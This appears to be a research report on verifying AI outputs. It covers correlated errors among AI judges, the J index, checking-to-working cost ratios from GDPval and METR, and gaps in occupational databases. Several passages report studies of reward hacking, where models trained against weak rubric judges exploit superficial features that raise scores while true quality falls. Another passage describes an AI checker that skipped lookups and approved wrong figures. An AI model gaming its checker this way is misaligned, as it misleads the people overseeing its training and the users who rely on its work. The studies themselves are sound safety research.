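Sometimes a few people cause much of the disagreement. Marino and colleagues found that alpha rose from 0.651 to 0.786 when they left out two of their six raters, one of whom tended to score low and the other high. A firm can correct for a reviewer it knows to be always harsh or always lenient.

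### When checkers are wrong together

Checkers who learned from the same material may make the same mistakes, in which case their agreement is weak evidence that they are right. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested this with nine AI judges from seven model families. Each judge read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The majority answer of 100 people counted as correct, and by that standard each judge was wrong about a third of the time. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one if their errors had been independent.

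The loss can be expressed as an effective number of votes. If *k* judges make errors with an average correlation of φ between pairs, then

effective votes = *k* / [1 + (*k* − 1)φ].

Kohli found an average correlation of 0.391, which makes nine judges worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 independent judges. Adding more similar judges could not raise that number above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

The judges' unanimous answers were therefore much less reliable than they seemed. Nine independent judges of this quality would be right about 99.99% of the time when they all agreed. These nine all agreed on 319 items and were right on 290 of them (90.9%). Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, almost the same as the best single judge's 71.8%.

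Some of these errors are debatable, because Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree. But the level of disagreement on each item explained only 7% to 14% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the accuracy independent judges would have achieved.

Training an AI judge to imitate experts builds in their mistakes. Buckley and colleagues fine-tuned a fairly small model on physicians' scores. On the 19-point diagnostic task, training on 93 scored answers from two cases raised the model's agreement with physicians from 46% to 61%. On three of the five tasks, it agreed with physicians at least as often as they agreed with each other. Buckley and colleagues acknowledge that the judge inherits the physicians' preferences and biases, so it makes physician-like verdicts easier to get but not more accurate.

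Rechecking the evidence helps more than adding votes. In *VADE*, Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2026) built a system that writes finance and law problems with model answers. One AI agent analyzes source documents, and another tries to reach the same conclusions without seeing the first analysis. *VADE* warns that "Agreement is not proof", since both agents may start from the same false premise. A third agent therefore checks the premises against the documents. Two reviewers with finance backgrounds examined 186 finished problems and flagged 15. Rechecking the sources confirmed substantive faults in 12 of those.

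### Testing a checker against an audit

An auditor can measure the false approval rate only by checking rejected work as well as approved work. In the earlier example of checkers who approved 66 of 100 outputs, an auditor who looked only at those 66 would find 12 wrong and report a rate of 18%. To learn that the false approval rate is 30% (12 of 40), the auditor must also find the 28 wrong outputs that the checkers rejected. Even then, with only 40 wrong outputs, the estimate has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way. With 400, the margin would be about 4.5 points.

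The index *J* combines the two kinds of error:

*J* = 1 − false positive rate − false negative rate.

The false positive rate is the false approval rate, and the false negative rate is the share of correct outputs the checker rejects. *J* therefore equals the approval rate for correct outputs minus the approval rate for wrong ones. It is 1 for a perfect checker and 0 for one who approves everything or decides by coin toss. When *J* is below 0, the checker approves wrong outputs at a higher rate than correct ones, which is the most literal form of crossover.

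*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of automated checkers used in AI training and gives error rates for two checkers on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems with known answers. The first uses fixed rules to compare the final answer with the key, and the second is a language model. The last two rows apply those rates to an AI that is right 60% or 20% of the time.

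| | Rule-based checker | AI checker |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 0% | 33.6% |
| False negative rate | 10.4% | 16.2% |
| *J* | 1 − 0 − 0.104 = 0.896 | 1 − 0.336 − 0.162 = 0.502 |
| Wrong share of approved answers, AI right 60% of the time | 0% | 21% |
| Wrong share of approved answers, AI right 20% of the time | 0% | 62% |

*J* also describes the training signal. If approval scores 1 and rejection 0, the AI checker gives correct answers an average score of 0.838 and wrong ones 0.336. Common training methods compare a model's different answers to the same question, so the signal comes from the gap between these averages, which is 0.502. The rule-based checker's gap is nearly 1.8 times as wide.

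Two checkers with the same *J* can have very different effects. One with a *J* of 0.5 might approve every correct output and half of the wrong ones, while another approves half of the correct outputs and no wrong ones. If the AI is right 20% of the time, two-thirds of the outputs the first checker approves will be wrong, while all those the second approves will be correct. The type of error can also matter in training. In a code-writing experiment that Gupta and Joshi cite, models trained at a *J* of 0.3 scored 14.6 when most errors were false approvals and 16.0 when most were false rejections, compared with 20.8 when there were no errors.

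A checker's error rates also depend on the field. Gupta and Joshi report that rule-based checkers recognize 86% to 93% of correct answers in mathematics, but only 35% to 58% on general science questions. Software tests tend instead to approve incorrect code. In one study, an automated search found incorrect code changes that passed the tests on 28.5% of sampled programming tasks. This is not a false approval rate, because it is a share of tasks rather than of wrong outputs.

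When software checks a proof, it certifies that the proof establishes the formal statement, but an expert must still judge whether that statement captures the intended problem. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of five collections of formal mathematics problems that recorded 4,833 findings, including statements that were trivially true and others that nobody could prove.

Most of the other example tasks are much harder to audit. Mammography is an exception, because later diagnoses can serve as the audit. For a court brief, the best audit available before a ruling may be a more senior lawyer's opinion. Nobody can tell whether a strategy memo or a long-range forecast is right until the outcome arrives, so a checker's false approval rate is unknown when it would be most useful.

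A more authoritative verdict, where one exists, can contradict a plausible automated one. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) tested three language models on the qualifying exam for Poland's public procurement tribunal. None passed the written part, in which candidates draft a legal judgment. An AI judge marked the same work using criteria from the official documents, and its marks often differed from the examining committee's. Three candidates are too few to estimate an error rate, but the AI judge's marks clearly could not replace the committee's.

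### Random errors and exploitable ones

How much harm a checker's errors do in training depends on whether the AI can learn to cause them. Gupta and Joshi call an error random if it is equally likely for all outputs that are equally correct. A systematic error depends on some other property of the output, and it becomes exploitable if the AI can produce that property often enough for training to reinforce it.

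Across the 58 studies, random errors mostly slowed learning. In one study, researchers reversed the checker's verdicts on 40% of the questions, and a model still improved from about 5% to 72% on MATH-500. It reached 76% with no reversals. When they reversed 50% of the verdicts, which makes *J* equal 0, the model learned nothing, as the theory predicts.

There are exceptions. Another model collapsed when only 30% of verdicts were reversed, although a *J* of 0.4 should have merely slowed its learning. Random errors can also leave a model permanently worse when the amount of training is fixed. In one study, the drop ranged from 0.2 to 30.7 percentage points.

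When a model can exploit a checker's false approvals, its real performance can collapse, or stall while its scores keep rising. In one controlled experiment, a model reached 85.6% accuracy with a sound checker and 0.6% with a checker that also approved any answer containing a particular feature. The model didn't exploit a similar error that occurred only half the time, because doing so didn't raise its score enough. Five of ten training runs also collapsed when an ordinary AI judge, with no planted errors, scored mathematics answers.

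A checker can therefore be noisy without being gameable. If an otherwise accurate checker reverses 30% of its verdicts at random, it approves 70% of correct outputs and 30% of wrong ones, so *J* is 0.4, and polishing a wrong output doesn't raise its chance of approval. A second checker approves every correct output and only the 2% of wrong ones that have a certain feature, so its *J* is 0.98. Once an AI learns to include that feature every time, the checker approves everything and its *J* falls to 0.

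The AI must also come across the error before it can exploit it. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) had an AI judge give extra credit for one of four superficial features, then trained a small model on the resulting scores. They tested each feature on health questions and on instruction-following. The model exploited the error in six of the eight settings, after 68 to 478 training steps. It tended to do so sooner when the feature was already common in good answers early in training.

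The model exploited two features in one field but not in the other. Wang and colleagues suggest that it rarely produced them in the second field, and that longer training might have uncovered them. How easily an AI can game a judge therefore depends on both the judge's weaknesses and the kind of answer the field calls for, which affects which weaknesses the AI will find.

Many AI judges also lean toward approval, a weakness that an average can hide. Marino and colleagues compared ten AI models with the median legal expert. One model, o3 mini, rated systems as more compliant than the expert did on 54% of the documents and as less compliant on under 2%. Its ratings still put the documents in roughly the same order as the experts' ratings did, with a rank correlation of 0.80. A developer looking only at the correlation could miss that most of the disagreements favored approval.

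A checker's record can also go out of date as the AI it checks improves. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of an AI checker that worked without an answer key. It approved 32% of wrong answers from a weak model and 83% of those from a much stronger one. The study compared different models, not successive stages of training, but it suggests that audits should use outputs from the AI that the checker will face.

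The evidence on training is narrow. Gupta and Joshi found that 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used a Qwen model, and that most of the tasks were mathematical. Nearly all the checkers were programs or AI models, although models trained on human ratings have misled people too. The distinction between random and exploitable errors should also apply when the checker is a partner at a law firm, but these studies don't show which of the partner's errors an AI would find.

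### A weak judge and a strong one

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, directly tested how a checker's ability affects what an AI learns. They trained a small language model to answer open-ended questions, about 12,500 in medicine and 19,800 in science. Each question had a rubric, and an AI judge decided which criteria the answer met. The score was the weighted share of criteria met. In each field, they trained the model once with a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) and once with a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B), keeping everything else the same.

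A panel of three more capable models marked the answers again but had no influence on training. Every 25 steps, the researchers took the criteria that the judge now marked as met but had not at the previous check, and calculated the share, weighted by importance, that all three panel members rejected.

| Field | Weak judge | Strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Rose from 39% to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
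| Science | Rose from 63% to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of the medical run with the weak judge, almost two-thirds of the new credit was for criteria that no panel member thought the answer met. This figure leaves out criteria the judge had already credited, so it is not the false share of the total score. Random changes in the judge's verdicts may explain part of the rise in that share, since they make up more of the new credit once real improvement slows. But random changes alone would not have kept the weak judge's scores rising after the panel's had leveled off.

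A separate test on HealthBench, a medical benchmark with rubrics written by physicians, supports this. The model trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the model trained with the strong judge kept its gains. Using larger models did not prevent the problem. When Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the weak-judge medical run with models two and four times the size or more, the rejected share again started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

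Before training, the weak judge looked only slightly worse than the strong one. Mahmoud and colleagues compared both judges with human experts on existing answers, using a measure that gives equal weight to passes and fails, where 100 is a perfect match. The weak judge scored 76 in medicine and 75 in science, and the strong judge scored 80 in both. Despite this small gap, results during training differed greatly between the two judges.

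The panel members scored only 79 to 81 on the same test, about the same as the strong judge, so their verdicts can be wrong too. They agreed with each other on 95% to 97% of criteria in a different set of answers, another sign that AI judges can agree far more often than they are right. Requiring all three to reject a criterion makes the estimates cautious but can't remove mistakes that all three share. Mahmoud and colleagues also ran each combination of field and judge only once, so they could not measure how much results vary between runs.

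Their table of judge errors lists 82.9% agreement with the panel, 10.3% false positives and 6.8% false negatives for the weak judge in medicine. These add up to 100%, so they are shares of all criteria, not of the unmet and met criteria separately. Subtracting both error figures from 1 therefore gives the agreement rate, not *J*. *J* also depends on how many criteria the answers really met, which the table omits. If the answers met 20% of the criteria, *J* would be about 0.53, and if they met half, about 0.66.

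### What the rubric leaves out

A better judge can apply a rubric more accurately, but it can't make up for what the rubric omits. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the medical model before and after training with the strong judge. The panel preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions when it used the rubrics, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when it judged overall quality without them.

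On seven-point scales, the trained model's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness. The rubrics are a likely explanation, since about 90% of their weight rewarded answers for including something and only about 9% went to avoiding errors or other faults. Listing the facts an answer should contain is easier than listing all the ways it could go wrong. Mahmoud and colleagues note that this evidence is correlational, because they did not retrain the model with a different balance of criteria.

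The comparison without rubrics was not entirely neutral, because its instructions required the panel to pay special attention to factual correctness and to rate a long answer with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate one. This may have exaggerated the preference for the original model, although most patients would probably want a judge to follow the same rule.

Buckley and colleagues found a similar gap in rubrics that physicians had used in published research. They gave GPT-5 only the opening words of four diagnostic cases, at most about 40 words each, and had their physician-trained judge score the answers. GPT-5 earned at least 80% of the available points on every case, even though in three of the four the correct diagnosis was not among the three it suggested. The judge may have been too lenient, but answers can also earn points under the rubric for weighing evidence and proposing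 sensible next steps, even when they pursue the wrong disease.

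## What does checking cost compared with doing the work?

The checking-to-working ratio is the time a competent person takes to check a piece of work, divided by the time they would take to do it themselves. If a tax return takes four hours to prepare and one to check, the ratio is 0.25. At a ratio of 1, the checker could have done the work in the time it took to check it.

The ratio of checking time to working time depends on how good the check has to be, because judging a draft correctly takes longer than just judging it. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, imagines two analysts who ask an AI for a one-page brief with figures from three companies' filings, a job that takes 90 minutes by hand. The first compares the draft with the filings, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The second reads the draft, likes it and finishes in six minutes. The second analyst was faster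 because they hardly checked the draft, which timing alone would not show.

Lijo models checking as a search. If a draft contains an error, the chance of still missing it after *V* minutes is e^(−*V*/*κ*), where *κ* is the average time needed to find an error. That chance is the false approval rate, so

checking time = *κ* × ln(1 / false approval rate).

With *κ* at 5 minutes, a checker needs 11.5 minutes to reach a false approval rate of 10%, 23 minutes to reach 1% and 34.5 minutes to reach 0.1%. For the 90-minute brief, the ratios of checking time to working time are 0.13, 0.26 and 0.38. Real searches won't follow this curve exactly, but a ratio is hard to interpret without the false approval rate it corresponds to.

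### GDPval

*GDPval* (2025), by Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues at OpenAI, is the broadest measurement of both the time taken to do work and the time taken to check it. It has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations in nine sectors, including software developers, lawyers, accountants and financial analysts. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work and matched them to O*NET, a US government database of what each occupation does. For a subset of 220 tasks, other experts in the same occupation compared AI deliverables with a professional's without being told which was which. Some may have guessed from the style, and one model, Grok, occasionally referred to itself by name.

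On that subset, the work took a professional 404 minutes on average and a review took 109. At median wages, the work cost $361 and the review $86. Reviewing therefore took 27% as long as doing the work and cost 24% as much.

These figures are less precise than they look. Software recorded the review times, but the working times are professionals' estimates, which other experts validated. Another table in the paper gives an average working time of 9.49 hours for the same subset, which would lower the ratio to 0.19. The median task took five hours and the longest took 100, so a few long tasks raise the average considerably. The reviewers also compared at least two deliverables, while managers usually have only one draft, which is quicker to read but gives them nothing to compare it with.

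Patwardhan and colleagues use these times to estimate how much faster an expert would work by trying the AI once, reviewing its draft and redoing the task if the draft is not good enough:

speedup = *H* / [*M* + *R* + (1 − *w*)*H*]

GPT-5, a 2025 model, took about 4.5 minutes to draft a task that took an expert 404 minutes, and reviewing the draft took 109 minutes. Experts preferred the AI's draft to the professional's on 39% of tasks. If the expert reviews every draft and does the task over in the other 61% of cases, the expected time is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes, which is 1.12 times as fast as working without AI.

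| Model | Drafts that beat the professional's | Speedup with no review | Speedup with review and redoing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327× | 0.87× |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186× | 1.02× |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161× | 1.08× |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90× | 1.12× |

GPT-5 saves an average of 44 minutes on a task that takes an expert 404 minutes. Without review, it would seem to save almost all of that time, but the expert still has to redo 61% of the tasks, so good drafts save only 158 minutes per task on average. Review takes 109 of those minutes and the model takes 4.5. In general, the AI saves time only if the share of drafts that are good enough (*w*) is greater than (*M* + *R*)/*H*, where *M* is the model's time, *R* is the review time and *H* is the time the expert needs to do the work. For a fast model, this threshold is roughly the ratio of checking time to working time. GPT-4o's drafts were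 good enough on 12.5% of tasks when that ratio was 0.27, so using it made the work slower.

The formula uses the pessimistic assumption that the expert starts again whenever the draft is worse than a professional's. When other experts rated GPT-5's losing drafts, their most common verdict was "acceptable but subpar", and only about 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic". Lijo therefore treats the speedup of 1.12 as a lower bound. The upper bound is 3.56, because the expert would still need 113.5 minutes even if every draft were usable as it stood. OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) reports a speedup of roughly 100 times, but acknowledges that this figure leaves out human oversight.

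As models improve, review takes up a larger share of the time a job takes. A 2026 poster for *GDPval* reports that the best model now matches or beats professionals on about 74% of tasks. If an expert accepted all of those drafts, and the other steps took as long as they do with GPT-5, the job would take about 219 minutes, half of it review. With a perfect model, review would be 96% of the job, so a firm could save little more time except by cutting the checking.

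### The price of a correct verdict

The formula also assumes that the review is always right, but two experts who compared the same deliverables agreed only 71% of the time, where coin tosses would give 50%. If every comparison had one right answer and experts made mistakes independently, 71% agreement would mean that each expert was right about 82% of the time, since 0.82² + 0.18² is about 0.71. Adding reviewers would make the verdict more accurate but increase the cost of checking.

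| Reviewers | Chance that the verdict is right | Average review time | Checking-to-working ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 82% | 109 minutes | 0.27 |
| Until two agree | 92% | 250 minutes | 0.62 |
| Until three agree | 96% | 388 minutes | 0.96 |

By this estimate, checking that is right 96% of the time costs nearly as much as doing the work. The table is only a rough guide, because Patwardhan and colleagues counted a tie as half a disagreement and some comparisons may have had no right answer. Experts also make some of the same mistakes, so extra reviewers would help less than the table suggests.

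Human review at this price is too expensive for most training. Reviewing 100,000 outputs would cost $8.6 million and take about 180,000 hours. Patwardhan and colleagues built a much cheaper automated grader that agrees with experts 66% of the time, five percentage points less than experts agree with each other. But the grader uses GPT-5, and it agreed with experts less often on work from capable OpenAI models, perhaps because models tend to favor their own answers. The experts also agreed with each other most about the weakest models, whose work was easiest to tell from a professional's. Comparisons may therefore become less reliable as AI improves.

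GDPval measures experts' approval, and nobody tracked what happened when someone relied on the work. The experts also considered structure, style and format. In a later version of the paper, Patwardhan and colleagues sorted the experts' reasons for preferring one deliverable to another. Those reasons included factual errors in 2.2% of GPT-5's samples, missing content in 5.4% and broken formatting in 5.1%. GPT-5 may have made few factual errors, but these figures can't include errors that no expert noticed. GDPval therefore can't provide a false approval rate to go with its ratio of 0.27.

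The GDPval paper doesn't show how the ratio of checking to doing the work varies between fields, because it gives one average review time for all 44 occupations. The 2026 poster does not update that figure. Brand and Burnham (2026) also point out in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* that GDPval's tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained. Work that depends on knowledge of a particular company probably takes longer to check.

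Figures from single fields can be very different. *Agentic AI for Commercial Insurance Underwriting with Adversarial Self-Critique* (2026) puts underwriting a case by hand at 120 minutes and reviewing and adjusting an AI's output at 5 to 10 minutes, a ratio of 0.04 to 0.08. The times alone don't show whether underwriting is unusually easy to check or the reviewers checked less thoroughly.

### When checkers stop looking

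Checkers can also choose to do less checking, sometimes for good reasons. In one of Lijo's examples, an error takes 5 minutes to find on average, 10 minutes to fix if the checker catches it and 600 minutes to deal with if it gets through. Checking is then worthwhile as long as more than 5/(600 − 10), or 0.85%, of drafts contain an error. Above that level, a checker who minimizes total time will check each draft just long enough that errors get through in only 0.85% of all drafts, however good the AI is.

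Suppose the AI improves, so that 2% of its drafts contain errors instead of 20%. The ideal checking time falls from 15.8 minutes to 4.3, while the share of all drafts that go out with an error stays at 0.85%. The false approval rate rises from 4% to 42%, because the same number of escaped errors now comes from a tenth as many wrong drafts. A sensible checker will therefore approve a larger share of the wrong drafts as the AI gets better. The client is no worse off as long as the AI's errors remain this rare, but if they become more common and the checker doesn't notice, many more will reach the client.

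Lijo tested what happens when a checker trusts the AI too much. The checker, a Claude model, reviewed short briefs containing nine figures from company filings and could look up any of them. Its instructions counted each lookup as 3 minutes and each missed error as 10 hours. Lijo put a wrong figure in 12 of the 40 briefs. When told the true error rate of 30%, the checker caught all 12. When told the rate was 3%, it made about seven fewer lookups per brief and missed 9 of the 12, a false approval rate of 75%. This saved 21 minutes of checking per brief but added an expected 135 minutes from missed errors.

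The checker could still recognize errors, and it corrected a wrong figure whenever it looked up a line that exposed it. A warning to treat claims about the AI's track record as unverified barely helped, and 7 of the 12 errors still got through. In 26 of those 40 reviews, the checker described the 3% figure as unverified and then looked up nothing. This was one AI model following prices in its instructions, so people may behave differently. But the result shows that reviewers in a field can have a cheap, decisive check and still approve most wrong work.

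Thorough checking can cancel out the benefit of using AI. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) found that AI sped up workers by 24.3% when they used it for parts of a task but slowed them by 17.7% when they handed over the whole task. Workers spent some of the extra time checking and correcting the AI's work. The comparison may exaggerate the effect, because less experienced workers were more likely to hand over whole tasks.

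### Checks by machine

Formal proofs take the least effort to check reliably. In September 2026, OpenAI's agents resolved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. According to OpenAI's account, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, the agents took about 88 hours to find the proof and another 17 to translate it into the proof language Lean and verify it. Checking therefore took about 0.19 times as long as finding the proof, although both figures are elapsed machine time. In *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, Cook (2026) estimates that people would have needed 132,800 hours to formalize the 166-page paper.

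Most of the 17 hours probably went to translation, because checking a finished Lean proof is fast. In a 2024 discussion with Huch and Carneiro, Morrison said that building Lean's entire mathematics library takes about 20 minutes. Once the producer has to supply the proof in Lean, the skeptic's share of the work is tiny.

Software tests are about as fast, but they check only part of what the client wants to know. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers of three open-source projects to review 296 AI-written code changes. The changes came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that uses automated tests to check whether an AI has fixed a real software problem. The maintainers did not know which changes were AI-written.

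The maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI changes that passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for their strictness. They accepted only 68% of a set of human-written changes that their own projects had previously merged, so METR divided the acceptance rates for AI changes by 0.68. On average, the adjusted rates were still 24 percentage points below the test scores. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an estimated even chance of success on tasks that take a person 50 minutes when judged by the tests, but only 8 minutes when judged by the maintainers.

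Not all of the rejected code was wrong. Some changes failed to fix the problem or broke other code, but the maintainers rejected others for poor style or for ignoring the project's conventions. The models dated from 2024 and 2025 and had only one attempt, whereas human programmers usually revise their code after feedback. METR had the maintainers record how long each review took and how long they would have needed to write the change themselves. Those times would have given a ratio of checking time to writing time for code, but METR's report doesn't include them.

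Tests can also reject correct work. OpenAI has warned that tests written for one particular fix can be too strict and fail other valid solutions. But in METR's small check of changes that had failed the tests, maintainers found a valid one for only 1 of 27 problems.

Many AI-written code changes may get no human review. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined 33,596 of them in popular open-source projects and found no recorded human review for 84%, although maintainers can read code without leaving a comment. When people do review AI-written code, they may take longer. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which AI-written code went through 11.8% more rounds than human-written code. Acceptance rates don't show whether the code is good. According to *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), studies disagree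 on whether projects accept AI changes more or less often than human ones, and reviewers may judge code by whether it looks plausible or passes its tests.

### Expensive checks and missing ones

Lijo's search model assumes that a checker who keeps looking will eventually find any error. That is true of a wrong figure in a brief if the filings are available. It is not true of a strategy memo that misjudges how a competitor will react, because nothing the board can read today would expose the mistake. If *u* is the share of wrong outputs whose errors no affordable check can reveal, the model becomes

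false approval rate = *u* + (1 − *u*) × e^(−*V*/*κ*).

Suppose *κ* is 5 minutes in two fields and checkers in both spend 23 minutes on each output. If *u* is 0 in the first field and 0.3 in the second, their false approval rates are 1% and 30.7%. Doubling the checking time cuts the first rate to 0.01% but the second only to 30.0%. A ranking based on checking time alone would rank the two fields equally, even though paying for more checking can solve the problem only in the first.

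The eight example tasks differ in both respects. GDPval includes lawyers, accountants and financial analysts but has no separate review times for them, so most of this table is based on judgment.

| Task | Cheapest useful check | What it leaves open | Could more spending settle it before the outcome? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-checked proof | Run the proof checker | Whether the formal statement is the intended one | Yes |
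| Code change with tests | Run the tests | Bugs the tests miss, damage to other code | Mostly |
| Tax return | Compare entries with the client's documents | Missing income, disputed rules | Mostly |
| Screening mammogram | A second reading, with a ratio of about 1 | Cancers that neither reader can see | Partly, with further scans or a biopsy |
| Court brief | Look up the citations | Whether the court will accept the argument | Partly |
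| Company valuation | Check the arithmetic and public inputs | Assumptions about growth and risk | No |
| Strategy memo | Check the facts and figures | Whether the advice will work | No |
| Multi-year policy forecast | Check the facts and past frequencies | Whether the probability is right | No |

A high ratio of checking cost to the cost of the work can mean different things. A second radiologist reading a mammogram repeats the first one's work but catches some cancers that the first missed. A second valuation also doubles the work, but it will often differ from the first, and a third would not show which was right.

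When correct verdicts are expensive but available, a developer can buy a few and use them to test a cheaper check. At GDPval's ratio of checking cost to work cost, auditing one output in 20 would cost about 1.4% as much as having people do all the work. A company can't do this for strategy memos, because there are no correct verdicts to buy.

Training can also raise *u*, even as it reduces the number of wrong outputs. Suppose an AI produces 100 wrong outputs, 70 with errors that a checker could find and 30 with errors that no check would reveal. If training against that checker removes 60 of the first kind and none of the second, 40 wrong outputs remain. Of these, 30 have errors that no check would reveal, so *u* has risen from 30% to 75%.

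## What do occupational databases already say about how checkable tasks are?

Eight tasks can be examined one by one, but ranking whole fields would require the same information about thousands. Governments keep databases that describe in detail what people do at work, but these contain very little about how anyone finds out whether the work was right.

### Tasks and how often people do them

O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database, divides about 900 occupations into tasks. Workers in each occupation, or experts on it, rate how relevant and important each task is and how often people do it. *Who Delegates to AI?* (Lee, Cheon and Kim, 2026) found usable five-point importance ratings for 17,951 of the 18,797 task statements.

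These ratings still come from people. According to O*NET's *What's New?* (2026), the August 2026 release updated the task ratings for 205 occupations. Other parts of the database now rely partly on AI. For example, AI and experts together produced the work styles data for 891 occupations.

The frequency ratings help estimate the number of cases per year, which is one part of the time-to-exposure estimate. Telling a 55% success rate from a 50% one takes about 1,560 cases from each producer. Someone who does a task every working day, about 250 times a year, would need just over six years, and someone who does it monthly would need 130. But the ratings describe one worker's routine, and an AI system with thousands of clients would accumulate cases far faster. The ratings also don't measure how long each case takes to produce an outcome.

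A single task statement can cover work that is easy to check and work that is hard to check. Jadad-Garcia and Jadad (2024), in *The Foundations of Computational Management*, quote one of a sales manager's tasks, to "direct and coordinate activities involving sales of manufactured products, or services". This could include adding up last month's orders, which anyone can check in minutes, and choosing which markets to enter, which may take years to judge. They also examined 18 task statements for corporate communications specialists and concluded that the statements lacked the detail a person or an AI would need to carry out the tasks.

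### Mistakes, supervision and inspection

O*NET's *Work Context* file also rates 894 occupations on 57 features of their working conditions. Each rating applies to a whole occupation, so a lawyer's briefs and billing get the same ratings.

In 2021, O*NET classed 30 of these features as physical conditions and 13 as structural characteristics of the job. One of the structural characteristics, the consequence of an error, seems close to checkability. ESDC's *Work Context*, a Canadian government list with matching items, defines the consequence of an error as the impact of a worker's mistake that was "not readily correctable".

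That definition covers how serious a mistake would be but not how soon people would discover it. An air traffic controller and an actuary who values a pension fund can both make very serious mistakes, but the controller's may come to light within minutes and the actuary's only after decades. The definition also covers only mistakes that are hard to correct, so the rating can't show in which jobs people usually catch mistakes in time.

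Another item on the Canadian list, freedom to make decisions, covers how much a worker can decide without supervision. A high rating suggests that few people check a decision before it takes effect, which may be because they have no way to check it or because they trust the worker.

The National Research Council's *A Database for a Changing Economy* (2010) lists O*NET's general work activities, some of which involve checking, such as inspecting equipment, judging the quality of objects or services, and evaluating whether information complies with standards. These items could help identify occupations that supply checkers, but they don't show how hard it is to check the checkers' own work.

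O*NET plans to increase the number of work-context features from 57 to 81 in a future release, adding remote work, workload and electronic performance monitoring, among others. Data on monitoring might show in which jobs employers already measure performance often. But measures that are easy to collect, such as calls answered per hour, may have little to do with whether the answers were right.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics also runs the Occupational Requirements Survey, which collects data from employers on the physical, environmental, educational and mental demands of jobs. Its supervision questions cover how closely supervisors review a worker's output. These questions are closer to measuring checking than anything in the task ratings, but even an exact count of reviews per week would not show how long each review takes or how many wrong outputs get through. A manager who skims 50 reports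 a day would have a far higher count than a law partner who spends two days on a single brief.

| Measure | Closest information in the two databases | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome delay | None; task frequency affects only how fast cases accumulate | Time from delivery to outcome |
| Outcome noise | None | How often good work fails and bad work succeeds |
| Checker expertise | Education and training of workers in the occupation | Who does the checking, and what they know |
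| Checking cost | Closeness of supervision | Time per review, and how many errors it catches |

Neither database records any of the four measures directly. Checker expertise has the best proxy, which is the training an occupation requires. A colleague often does the checking, so that training roughly indicates what the checker knows, but the proxy fails when the checker is a client. Outcome noise has no usable proxy and would be the hardest of the four to add with a questionnaire, because people who see only their own results often can't tell how much of a success was luck.

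### Earlier scores that included feedback

Economists have tried to fill some of these gaps by scoring the tasks themselves. In *What Can Machines Learn, and What Does It Mean for Occupations and the Economy?* (2018), Brynjolfsson, Mitchell and Rock rated tasks on their suitability for machine learning. Their rubric built on criteria Brynjolfsson and Mitchell had proposed a year earlier, including that a task should give clear feedback, with goals and measures people can define. They found, as Lee and colleagues note, that suitability often varies sharply among tasks within the same occupation.

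Their suitability score does not measure checkability, because the criteria also included tolerance for error. Suppose a company uses machine learning to write thousands of product descriptions, and nobody minds if a few are wrong. This tolerance raises the task's suitability score, but it may also mean that nobody looks for the mistakes.

In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2025), Daron Acemoglu divides tasks more simply, into those that are easy for AI to learn and those that are hard. Easy tasks have a reliable, observable measure of success and a simple link between action and result. In hard tasks, the right action depends heavily on context and there is no objective measure of success. One of his examples of a hard task is diagnosing and treating a persistent cough. Allowing for hard tasks lowered his estimate of AI's ten-year effect on productivity by roughly a fifth.

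Acemoglu's split is close to the idea behind verifier's law, but he uses it to predict slower progress on hard tasks, not more convincing mistakes. It also has only two categories, and a ranking needs to distinguish a screening mammogram, whose objective outcome can take up to two years to arrive, from a strategy memo, which may never have one.

Jadad-Garcia and Jadad include objective outputs among the five criteria of their task index, along with others such as repetitiveness and standardized inputs. More recent work has mostly measured things other than whether outputs are objective. A 2026 review by HumRRO, a personnel research organization, and the center that develops the US database covered 19 prominent studies of AI's impact on work and proposed 16 new indices. These would measure how AI affects workers' knowledge, skills and performance, and whether it replaces or assists them.

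### The RL Feasibility Index

In *What Jobs Can AI Learn?*, Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink (2026) scored verification and feedback separately for 17,951 tasks. Their index estimates how feasible it would be to train a language model on each task with reinforcement learning. They published it in May 2026 and later revised it with newer AI models.

An AI model, Gemini 3.8 Flash in the revised version, received an occupation, one of its tasks and a rubric. It gave a zero to any task it classified as requiring a physical body, because this kind of training takes place in software. It scored every other task from 1 to 10 on eight dimensions and wrote a short justification before each score.

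| Dimension | A score of 1 | A score of 10 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| D1: Verification | Only rare experts can judge it, and they disagree | A program can check it completely | 5.2 |
| D2: Simulability | Needs live markets or real people with something at stake | Already digital and very cheap to copy | 5.6 |
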